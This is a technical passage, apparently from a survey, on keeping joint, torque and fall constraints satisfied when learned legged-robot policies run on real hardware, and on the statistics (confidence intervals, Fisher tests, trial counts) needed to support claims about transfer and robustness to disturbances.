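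The robust baseline, RAMU, trains on one simulator and makes cautious estimates of future reward and cost, with no learned adversary. With RAMU, the Go1 followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed because it trained without domain randomization, and suggest combining the two. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about robust training in general.

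The car's policies were also trained with domain randomization and a smaller cost budget in simulation, either 7.5 or 0, in the hope that the margin would absorb the simulator's errors. The smaller budgets lowered the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in training, so that result partly reflects the limits of the algorithm. Widening the randomized range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not stop the simulated car from breaking its constraint.

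SPiDR has an explicit constraint but no adversary, and As and colleagues report no pushes or other deliberate disturbances in the real trials. The Go1 trained with domain randomization therefore broke its joint limit while walking as commanded, and simulator error alone was enough to cause the violation.

### A layer that corrects every command

A designer can correct a policy's commands while the robot runs instead of changing the training. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a layer that does this between a learned policy and the motors of a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. The layer solves a quadratic program 400 times a second to find the joint accelerations closest to the policy's command that stay within limits on joint angle, joint speed, torque and the distance between body parts.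 Each solution took about 0.35 milliseconds.

The layer turns every limit into a limit on acceleration. For joint speed, the rule is:

acceleration ≤ k × (speed limit − current speed)

If k is 20 and the limit is 10 rad/s, a joint turning at 9 rad/s may accelerate at no more than 20 rad/s², and a joint already at 10 rad/s may not accelerate at all. Unlike an average budget, the rule applies at every step, and an engineer can change the limit without retraining the policy.

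Muraccioli and colleagues compared the policy alone with two versions of the layer. One version stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would cause. Each ran on the real H1 for about a minute with a commanded speed of zero, but the robot drifted instead of standing still.

| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | Layer that matches torques | Layer that matches accelerations |
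|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The policy was trained with limits on joint angle, torque and ankle collisions, but it still exceeded its torque limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and nearly three times as often on the H1 robot, with nobody pushing it. Part of the difference probably comes from the robot model, since the mass in the manufacturer's description was off by more than 8 kg and the researchers could correct this only approximately. The torque-matching layer cut the total number of violations by 92%.

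Almost all of the layer's benefit in this test came from reducing torque violations. Torque is the easiest limit to enforce because a controller can clip any command at the maximum. If clipping removed every torque violation and changed nothing else, 1.07 violations per second would remain, which is more than with the torque-matching layer but fewer than with the acceleration-matching one. Muraccioli and colleagues didn't test simple clipping on the real robot, so the hardware results don't show how much the rest of the layer contributes.

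Only joint-speed violations remained with the layer on, and the policy had never been trained to respect that limit. The layer estimates outside forces from the robot's motion, and this estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. If the resulting acceleration error never exceeds δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can go over it by at most δ/k. An error of 10 rad/s² with k = 20 would allow an excess of 0.5 rad/s. Muraccioli and colleagues count how often the real joints broke the limit but don't report by how much. They also don't say whether a long violation counts once or at every reading. Because of this, and because each controller ran for only about a minute, the gap between 0.80 and 1.05 may not mean much.

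Survival was tested only in simulation, because falls could damage the real robot. At an aggressive walking speed, a trial ended when the robot fell, collided with itself or violated a joint limit. The policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and every trial ended with a joint-limit violation or a self-collision. With the two versions of the layer, the medians were 2.96 and 3.10 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall. On uneven ground, the median was 10 to 11 seconds with or without the layer. In about 5% of trials with the torque-matching layer and 11% with the acceleration-matching one, no command could satisfy all the limits at once.

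The layer therefore kept the simulated robot's joints within their limits but did not keep the robot upright, because none of its constraints covered falling. Kick tests have the opposite problem, since a robot that stays upright may still have overloaded a motor.

The study's one hardware test under unfamiliar conditions used a different robot, a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm, whose policy had no safety training. When the researchers started the arm in the manufacturer's default posture instead of the one used in training, it exceeded a joint limit and shut itself down. With either version of the layer, it stayed within the limit. The researchers don't report how many times they repeated the test.

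### Share of time over a torque limit

Muraccioli and colleagues trained the H1's policy with constraints as terminations, a method that Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced on the Solo-12, a light quadruped. Pierre-Alexandre Leziart co-wrote both papers. During training, breaking a limit removes part of the reward that the robot could still earn:

share removed = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

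If a joint exceeds its 3 N·m limit by 0.5 N·m when the largest recent excess is 2 N·m and p is 0.25, the robot loses 6.25% of its remaining reward. If it breaks several limits at once, it loses only the largest of the shares. For limits that the robot should never break, such as the ban on knees hitting the ground, p is 1. For the others, including torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every limit, the simulated robot never learned to walk. They attribute this to strict enforcement hindering exploration.

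Tests on the real Solo-12 then measured how much of the time at least one joint's torque exceeded 3 N·m as the robot attempted four obstacles. One version of the method rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, and the other made following it a constraint. Four networks were trained with each version, and each network made ten attempts per obstacle.

| Obstacle | Speed as reward: crossed | Speed as reward: time over limit | Speed as constraint: crossed | Speed as constraint: time over limit |
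|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, front | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

With 160 attempts per version, this is one of the larger hardware records for a constraint unrelated to falling. The version that crossed obstacles more often spent about three times as long over the torque limit. On the sideways stairs, the other version often did not try to climb, which kept its torque low, just as a robot can stay safe by avoiding its opponent.

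Chane-Sane and colleagues say that the robot satisfies the torque constraint, and their recording of one platform climb shows knee torques within the 3 N·m limit. Over all attempts at the platform, however, at least one joint exceeded the limit for 1.1% or 3.4% of the time. This violates the constraint if the robot must never exceed 3 N·m, but may satisfy it if the robot is allowed to do so for some share of the time.

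The obstacles served as the disturbances, and the researchers report no pushes. Motion-capture cameras and a known map of the course gave the robot the height of the ground around it, so the test did not include the errors of a real terrain sensor. The training method uses explicit constraints but no adversary.

### Twenty-five minutes outdoors

The longest log comes from Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They trained policies for six quadrupeds and a two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kg, using only three reward terms and 11 constraints. All seven robots walked in simulation, and two, Raibo and the Mini-cheetah, also walked in the real world.

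Their algorithm keeps a policy away from its limits by adding a logarithm to the reward for each constraint:

maximise reward + Σ log(d − cost) / t

As the cost approaches the budget d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. Halving the gap between the cost and the budget doubles the gradient that pushes the cost away from d. The setting t controls how early this push becomes strong.

This leaves a margin below the limit without anyone setting a stricter one. In simulation, Raibo's joints were outside their allowed angles in 1.5% of readings, against a limit of 2.5%. With P3O, a common alternative that penalises a policy only once it exceeds the limit, the figure was exactly 2.5%. A policy that only just meets the limit in simulation will exceed it if the real robot does even slightly worse.

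Kim and colleagues logged about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo walked outdoors on a hiking route and around a campus. These are the shares of joint readings outside the allowed range:

| Quantity | Limit | Simulation | Real Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speed | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Joint torque | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The real robot, Raibo, stayed well within all three constraints after training without an adversary. In outdoor tests it met steep and slippery slopes, leaves that hid obstacles, and soft ground. The simulated terrains were hills, steps and stairs, so some types of real ground were absent from training. The researchers list no measured pushes. They also ran no other method on Raibo over the same routes, so it is unclear from the log whether an easier method would have done as well.

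Depending on the units, "10 violations per second" and "constraint satisfied" can describe nearly the same behaviour. Raibo has 12 joints and its policy runs 100 times a second, which makes 1,200 joint readings a second if the log has the same rate. The three shares add up to 1% of readings, or 12 violations a second, and a budget of 2.5% on each of the three quantities would allow up to 90. By this count, Raibo met all its constraints but broke its limits slightly more often than the H1 did with its policy alone, at 10.04 a second. This doesn't mean that Raibo was less safe, because the H1's researchers may have counted differently and the limits on the two robots were not equally strict.

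### A comparison of algorithms and learning on the robot

*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (2023), by Lee, Schroth and colleagues at ETH Zurich, provides less evidence about violations on real robots. According to Chane-Sane and colleagues, it applies a modified version of P3O to a wheeled quadruped. According to As and colleagues, its constraints mainly shape the robot's gait, and its evaluation is largely qualitative and checks the constraints in simulation. They describe the work of Kim and colleagues in the same words, although that paper contains the 25-minute outdoor log, so their description doesn't settle whether the ETH researchers logged violations on the real robot.

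Chane-Sane and colleagues also rebuilt P3O using techniques from both the ETH study and Kim and colleagues' paper. On flat ground in simulation, the Solo-12 exceeded its torque limit 8% of the time with this version, compared with 0.5% with constraints as terminations. P3O learned only after they turned two of the constraints into rewards. Researchers usually tune their own method better than competing ones, so an independent comparison would probably find a smaller gap.

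Zero-shot transfer leaves open what happens to a constraint when a robot learns in the real world. In Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, the authors address this with a method called ROGER, which changes the weights of the reward and the penalties as the robot approaches a limit. For a single limit, the reward's weight is:

1 − (estimated penalty / limit)²

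The training objective splits its weight between forward speed and a penalty for tilting the body. With a tilt limit of 0.2 rad, an estimated tilt of 0.1 rad puts 75% of the weight on forward speed and 25% on the penalty. At an estimated tilt of 0.2 rad, all the weight is on the penalty. The estimate accounts for the randomness of the robot's exploration.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong recorded roll and pitch throughout training on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg quadruped, and report almost no violations with ROGER. A well-tuned fixed penalty also did well, with about three violations in 25,000 steps, so ROGER's advantage on this robot is mainly that it needs less tuning and earns more reward. They also report that a physical quadruped learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling, and they show it learning with a moving load, on a slippery surface, on loose gravel and on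 a field of random steps. The absence of falls doesn't show that the tilt stayed within 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees), since a quadruped can tilt much further before it tips over.

### Margins, runtime layers and adversaries

None of these studies measured a constraint on a real robot under a deliberate, measured push, so they can't show that an adversary is unnecessary. They do show that the first problem on real hardware is often an inaccurate simulator. The Go1 exceeded its joint budget and the H1 its torque limits during ordinary walking. An adversary that only pushes on the torso would address simulator errors indirectly at best. One that also alters masses and motor strengths would target the same errors that SPiDR does.

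A margin can be enough when the main risk is a moderate simulator error. Raibo's log is the best evidence, since the barrier left slack in simulation and the real robot stayed inside the limit on rough ground. But a margin's effectiveness doesn't depend only on its size. On the race car, a budget of zero didn't work, while SPiDR's penalty, which is largest where the simulators disagree, did. SPiDR's margin also covers only the kinds of variation in its random draws, so if the draws contain no pushes, the penalty doesn't account for the robot's response to one.

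A runtime layer is the best-supported way to enforce limits on the robot's own joints and motors, because it acts at every step and works with a policy that someone else trained. None of the adversarial studies of legged robots logged violations of joint or torque limits on hardware in this way, so there is no evidence that training against an adversary would do better. The layer is much less useful against falls. Recovering from a shove may require more torque than the limit allows, in which case the layer protects the motor but the robot falls.

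For falls, hardware tests give some support to training against an adversary. In rope tests on the Spirit S40, the policy trained with random disturbances failed under less force than the one trained against an adversary, although the randomized baseline was suspiciously weak. The tests did not include a policy with a SPiDR-style penalty.

A direct comparison would test these methods on one robot. An experimenter could train three Go1 policies, one with randomization, one with SPiDR's penalty and one against an adversary. Each would run with and without a runtime layer while the experimenter pulled on the robot through a force gauge and logged joint angles, torques and falls. The adversarially trained policy might fall less often than the other two while overloading its motors more.

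## How transfer claims have been measured and what the trial counts support

An experimenter making such a comparison has to decide in advance what to do to the robot, what to log and how many runs to give each policy. Existing hardware studies made these choices very differently, so a claim that a policy "transferred" can rest on thirty runs with a force gauge or on a video of a kick. The table lists the main hardware tests of robots trained against an adversary.

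| Study and robot | Disturbance | Size known? | Recorded | New to the robot by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, S40 | Rope pulls, slope, foam mounds | Pulls only, by force gauge | Falls | Size, kind and source |
| Wang and colleagues, Go2 | Pulls by a person | Yes, over time | Whether it fell | Size and source |
| Long and colleagues, Aliengo | Kicks and pulls | No | Whether it stayed up | Unclear |
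| Shi and colleagues, ANYmal | False commands and orientation readings | Yes, in software | Loss of balance | Size |
| Zhang and colleagues, G1 | Five types of terrain | No | Completed crossings | Kind (loose ground) |
| Wu and colleagues, Go2 | A human opponent | Opponent's speed only | Falls, exits, collisions | Source |
| Zhai and colleagues, quadrotor | Extra weight | Yes, by weight | Error in rotation speed | Unclear |
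| Jian and colleagues, claw | Altered joint commands | Yes, in software | Completed turns | Size |

In four of the eight tests, the experimenters knew the size of the disturbance in the same units as the training bound. In two of those four, they corrupted signals in software. This method is exact and easy, but it only works for sensor errors and motor commands, not for physical disturbances such as shoves.

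Most records give only a yes or no result at the end of a run. None of the eight studies reported how many steps were unsafe on the real robot or how its torques compared with a limit.

The word "unseen" is just as imprecise. Nguyen and colleagues handle it best because they specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designer promises the robot will work. A reader can therefore tell whether each run fell inside or outside it. Lee and Lee also set a clear boundary, but only in simulation.

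A condition can be new to the network even if the engineers have already used it for tuning. For example, As and colleagues tuned their penalty weight on the real robot. A fair test in such a case would need a floor or load that nobody had used during tuning.

### Two shoves with the same peak

Even a measured force can mislead if researchers publish only its peak, as the Go2's results showed. If nothing resists a push, the robot's speed changes by the push's impulse divided by the robot's mass. Two sideways shoves on a 15 kg quadruped could both rise evenly to 120 N and fall evenly back to zero, yet change its speed by different amounts because one lasts longer.

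| | Short shove (0.1 s) | Long shove (0.6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 120 N | 120 N |
| Impulse (½ × peak × duration) | 6 N·s | 36 N·s |
| Change in speed if nothing resists | 0.4 m/s | 2.4 m/s |

A simple model treats the robot as a weight balanced on stiff legs. If its body is 0.3 m above the ground and its feet are 0.3 m apart, it can stop itself without taking a step as long as its sideways speed stays below:

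0.15 × √(9.81 / 0.3) ≈ 0.86 m/s

The short shove leaves the robot well within this limit. During the long shove, the feet push back, so the robot won't really reach 2.4 m/s, but in this model they can't push hard enough to keep it from having to step or fall. Both shoves have the same peak force, so a table of peak forces would not distinguish them.

Impulse alone is misleading in the other direction. A steady 10 N pull for 10 seconds has an impulse of 100 N·s, but the same robot could withstand it indefinitely because its feet can resist a steady force of about 74 N. *ADP* reports the impulse that its humanoid survives in 80% of attempts, which is therefore a good summary only if all the pushes are short and of similar length.

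Force over time is the safest measurement to publish. Nguyen and colleagues published it for all 30 pull runs on the S40 and also tracked the gauge's motion, so readers can calculate the impulses from their plots. For the Go2 they report only summary peaks, so readers can't calculate the impulses.

Peak force also depends on how the run ends, because a fall stops a pull before it can grow. The same effect influences the counts above and below 55 N. With the gameplay filter, the S40's peak force averaged 67.5 N in safe runs and 59.8 N in failed ones. With the critic filter, the averages were 73.7 N and 53.6 N. Fixing the forces beforehand would remove this effect.

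### What ten runs can show

These studies most often use ten runs per condition. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true safe rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method sets the lower end at the safe rate that would have a 2.5% chance of producing a result at least as good as the one observed, and the upper end at the rate that would have a 2.5% chance of producing one at least as bad. For ten safe runs out of ten, the lower end solves p^10 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.69, so a perfect score is compatible with a robot that falls in about three runs out of ten on average.

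Other methods give slightly narrower ranges than the exact interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists the Wilson interval for every possible count out of ten. For seven it is 40% to 89%, compared with an exact interval of 35% to 93%, and for ten it is 72% to 100%, compared with 69% to 100%. The Wilson formula is an approximation, and *AnyRank* (2026), which proposes a method for ranking robot policies, warns that hardware budgets are often too small for approximate statistics to be reliable. The exact interval is therefore the more cautious choice here.

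This table gives exact intervals for published counts, along with p, the chance probability from Fisher's exact test.

| Comparison on the real robot | Counts | Exact 95% intervals | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40 pulls: gameplay filter / no filter | 7 of 10 / 0 of 10 | 35–93% / 0–31% | 0.003 |
| S40 pulls: gameplay filter / critic filter | 7 of 10 / 4 of 10 | 35–93% / 12–74% | 0.37 |
| S40 rough course: gameplay filter / critic filter | 10 of 10 / 5 of 10 | 69–100% / 19–81% | 0.03 |
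| Go2 pulls: gameplay filter / factory controller | 8 of 10 / 7 of 10 | 44–97% / 35–93% | 1.0 |
| Go1 on oil: Lin and colleagues' filter / no filter | 25 of 30 / 2 of 30 | 65–94% / 1–22% | < 0.001 |
| G1 terrain, 2025: adversarial / randomized | 90 of 100 / 64 of 100 | 82–95% / 54–73% | < 0.001 |

The data strongly support that a safety filter is better than none. They also support that the gameplay filter is better than the critic filter on rough ground, though not by a wide margin. Under pulls, the difference between the two filters could easily be due to chance.

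A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the filters are equally good, though. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the counts. Their two policies flipped and served a pancake in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts, and they calculated a 0.11 probability that the second had the higher true success rate. The same calculation on 7 of 10 and 4 of 10 gives a probability of about 0.10 that the critic filter is safer than the gameplay filter. The evidence favours the gameplay filter but is too weak to settle which is safer.

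With ten runs per policy, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 5% only when the policies differ by at least six successful runs, such as nine against three, or by five if one policy scores ten or zero. Detecting smaller real differences takes far more runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the 5% level takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The standard formula behind that figure gives 42 runs per policy for 70% against 40%, the rates observed with the two filters, and 294 for 80% against 70%, the Go2's rates with the gameplay filter and the factory controller.

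Comparing many methods at once makes chance findings more likely. In the touchdown game, S2C was safe in 17 of 20 rounds and was compared with four baselines. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by four, giving 1.25%. S2C's lead over the reward penalty and PPO-Lagrangian, each safe in 8 of 20 rounds, meets this threshold (p = 0.008), but its lead over CPO, safe in 10 of 20, does not (p = 0.04). *AnyRank* notes that ranking every policy against every other makes the threshold stricter still, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies.

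A small p-value also doesn't show how safe the better policy is. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) make this objection to Fisher's test and similar tests in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, since two poor policies can differ as clearly as two good ones. They recommend a lower bound on each policy's success rate. That bound, which is 69% on the rough course, is more useful than the p-value to someone deciding whether to stand next to the S40.

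### How many safe runs a 99% claim needs

Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a robot is safe in at least 99% of runs. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n safe runs in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A single fall along the way raises the requirement to 473 runs. A safe rate of 95% needs 59 runs without a fall, and ten runs without a fall support only 74%. (That is higher than the 69% above because the buyer cares only about the lower end, while the interval splits its 5% between both ends.)

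If each run takes three minutes including the reset, 299 runs take about 15 hours. That is tedious but feasible for a laboratory with a robot that can survive being pulled over. No adversarially trained robot in these studies has come close to completing 299 runs without a failure.

The 299 safe runs would still support a claim only about disturbances like those tested. If every pull was 40 N from the left, the runs would not show how the robot copes with a pull from the right. Nguyen and colleagues' standard requires every load inside the bound to be safe. No number of random runs can establish that, although a single failure can refute it. The Go2's five safe runs out of five within 50 N are compatible with a true safe rate as low as 48%.

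### Counting pulls instead of runs

The same S40 data look much more precise when each pull, rather than each run, counts as a trial. The robot withstood 53 of 56 pulls with the gameplay filter and 22 of 28 with the critic filter. If each pull were an independent trial, the 95% interval for the gameplay filter would be 85% to 99%, and Fisher's test comparing the two filters would give p = 0.05 instead of the 0.37 for whole runs.

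Nguyen and colleagues required a one-second gap between pulls, which lets the effects of one die away before the next begins. But the pulls in a run still share a robot, a battery, a patch of floor and a person, who may pull more gently or roughly on some days than on others. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula, where m is the number of pulls per run and ρ is the correlation between pulls in the same run:

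effective sample = number of pulls / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 56 pulls in 10 runs, the average number of pulls per run, m, is 5.6. A correlation of 0.2 between pulls in the same run would reduce the effective sample to about 29 pulls, and a correlation of 1 would reduce it to ten. The actual correlation is unknown and can't be estimated cleanly from these data because a fall ends a run, so it is safer to use runs as the unit of analysis.

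The two counts are consistent. A robot that withstands 94.6% of pulls would get through an average run of 5.6 pulls about 73% of the time, close to the observed 7 runs in 10. A reader who sees only "withstood 53 of 56" may miss that this robot falls in roughly every third or fourth run.

### An adversary trained against the finished filter

All of these statistics come from pulls by one person with a rope. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against each controller, including the finished gameplay filter, using forces within the original 50 N bound. They then played every controller against every adversary for 1,000 games, using the same 1,000 starting states for each pairing. They also drew random disturbances, either from the whole allowed set or only from its extremes.

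| Safe rate in simulation | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Learned safety controller | Gait with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Adversary trained against the critic filter | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Adversary trained against the learned controller | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Adversary trained against the gait | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
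| Random, whole set | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Random, extremes only | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The three safety methods appear to perform similarly and fairly well under random disturbances, but the gameplay filter lost 97% of its games against its own adversary. These games take place in simulation, so simulator error can't explain the losses. The forces also stayed within the bound, and the filter fails by the elevator standard.

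The filter fell in 55% to 65% of games even against the adversaries trained for other controllers, so Nguyen and colleagues are generous when they write that only its own adversary exploits it.

The adversary trained against the gameplay filter brought the critic filter down to 0.10, far lower than the critic filter's own adversary did. The critic filter's own adversary had evidently missed that filter's worst weakness, so the 0.03 and 0.44 also don't show that the critic filter is sturdier against an adversary trained to beat it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter was harder to beat and so forced its adversary to learn better attacks. Each figure in the table is therefore an upper limit on a controller's worst-case safety, and a better adversary could lower it.

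The hardware results look much more like the random rows. If the real S40 had a 3% chance of surviving each run, the probability of seven or more safe runs out of ten would be a few in a billion. With an 84% chance, seven or fewer safe runs would happen about a fifth of the time. The comparison is rough, because the person sometimes exceeded 50 N and the simulated games were not pull runs. Still, it suggests that a person pulling on a rope tests a robot about as hard as random forces do. The ETH experiment, in which only three of 100 volunteers toppled a simulated ANYmal, is consistent with this.

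For one robot over a few months, the random rows are probably the better forecast, because a real robot rarely meets an optimal attacker. Wind and gravel aren't aimed, and people who bump into a delivery robot don't recompute the force at every time step. But rare pushes add up across many robots. A robot that people bump 20 times a day would meet the one-in-15,625 push from the earlier example about every two years, while a fleet of 1,000 such robots would meet more than one a day. The random rows are also a poor forecast when someone wants to knock the robot over and can try repeatedly.

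Nguyen and colleagues give a better answer to the objection that worst cases are unrealistic. They argue that worst-case safety covers only the conditions the designer includes, so a designer who doesn't care about a condition should leave it out. Their stress test limits the size and position of the force but not how quickly it changes, which Shi and colleagues' attack does limit. Retraining the S40's adversary under a limit that matches a human arm would show whether the 3% depends on forces that no person could apply.

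Simulated adversaries could also improve the rope test. If the trained adversary mostly pushes from the right when two feet are off the ground, the person can pull from that side at that moment, so the hardware runs would test a known weakness.

### Planning the runs

Researchers who test learned policies for robot arms have faced many of the same problems. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then failed in all 8 runs from the same starting positions after the laboratory was reorganised. Had they tested one policy before the change and a competitor after it, they would have mistaken the effect of the reorganisation for a difference between the policies. They recommend alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is running. Blinding is less effective in a rope test, because the evaluator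 can recognise the filter when the robot crouches, but shuffling the order would still cancel out the effects of motors warming up or the rope-puller's arm tiring.

They also recommend writing down what counts as success before the first run, and having someone other than the person who wrote the definition judge the runs. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. Judges could disagree in the same way about a run in which a quadruped's knee briefly touches the ground.

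Vincent and colleagues add two requirements for any confidence interval to be valid. One run must not influence another, and test conditions must not drift between runs, as they do when the light changes at sunset. Experimenters also need to fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions beforehand. The paper warns against continuing to run trials until enough results look good. A policy that survives a 25-second pull only 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so a demonstration reported without the number of attempts can't rule out a success rate that low.

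Experimenters can validly stop early if they use a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer of them. An ordinary interval becomes invalid if the experimenter uses it to decide when to stop. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, advises reporting either a sequential result or a fixed-sample interval, but not both.

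Grading each run, instead of recording only success or failure, reduces the number of trials needed even further. According to the same survey, a sequential test on graded scores needed 18 trials to establish a gap that took 80 with success or failure alone. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a procedure of this kind and validates it on simulated and real robots. For a quadruped, a natural graded score is the smallest clearance between the body and the ground in each run, which is almost the safety margin g that Nguyen and colleagues already use in training. This score can distinguish a robot that comes within 1 cm of touching the ground from one that never drops below 8 cm, even if both stay up.

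However, an average clearance can hide a rare severe failure, as the average did with drone B's one bad flight. Vincent and colleagues avoid this by bounding the whole distribution of scores, including its worst end. A safety study should do the same, or report the graded score alongside the number of falls.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real with simulated trials saves up to a quarter of the hardware runs when the two agree closely, and none when they are nearly unrelated. That agreement is most in doubt for disturbances outside the training set, so simulated runs are least able to replace real ones there, where they would help most.

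### A minimum report

Nguyen and colleagues' study comes closest to giving readers what they need. It states the training bound, defines a fall, plots the S40's pulls and gives the result for a tailored adversary. It lacks confidence intervals, the order of the runs, and logs of joint angles and torques. A complete report on a hardware test would include:

1. The training bound in physical units, everything the adversary could change, and how fast it could change it.
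2. A definition of failure, fixed before the first run, that covers brief contacts and near-falls.
3. The force, its direction and the feet on the ground over time for every push. For drones, this would be the wind force, estimated from the measured acceleration.
4. The number of runs planned and every attempt made, as counts with exact intervals, plus the number of separately trained networks.
5. The same runs with the robot's factory controller and with a policy trained on random disturbances, in shuffled order.
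6. The highest value of each constrained quantity and the share of time it spent over its limit, including in runs without a fall.
7. The safe rate in simulation against an adversary trained on the finished policy, next to the rate under random disturbances.
8. A short account of each failure, with the disturbance that came just before it.
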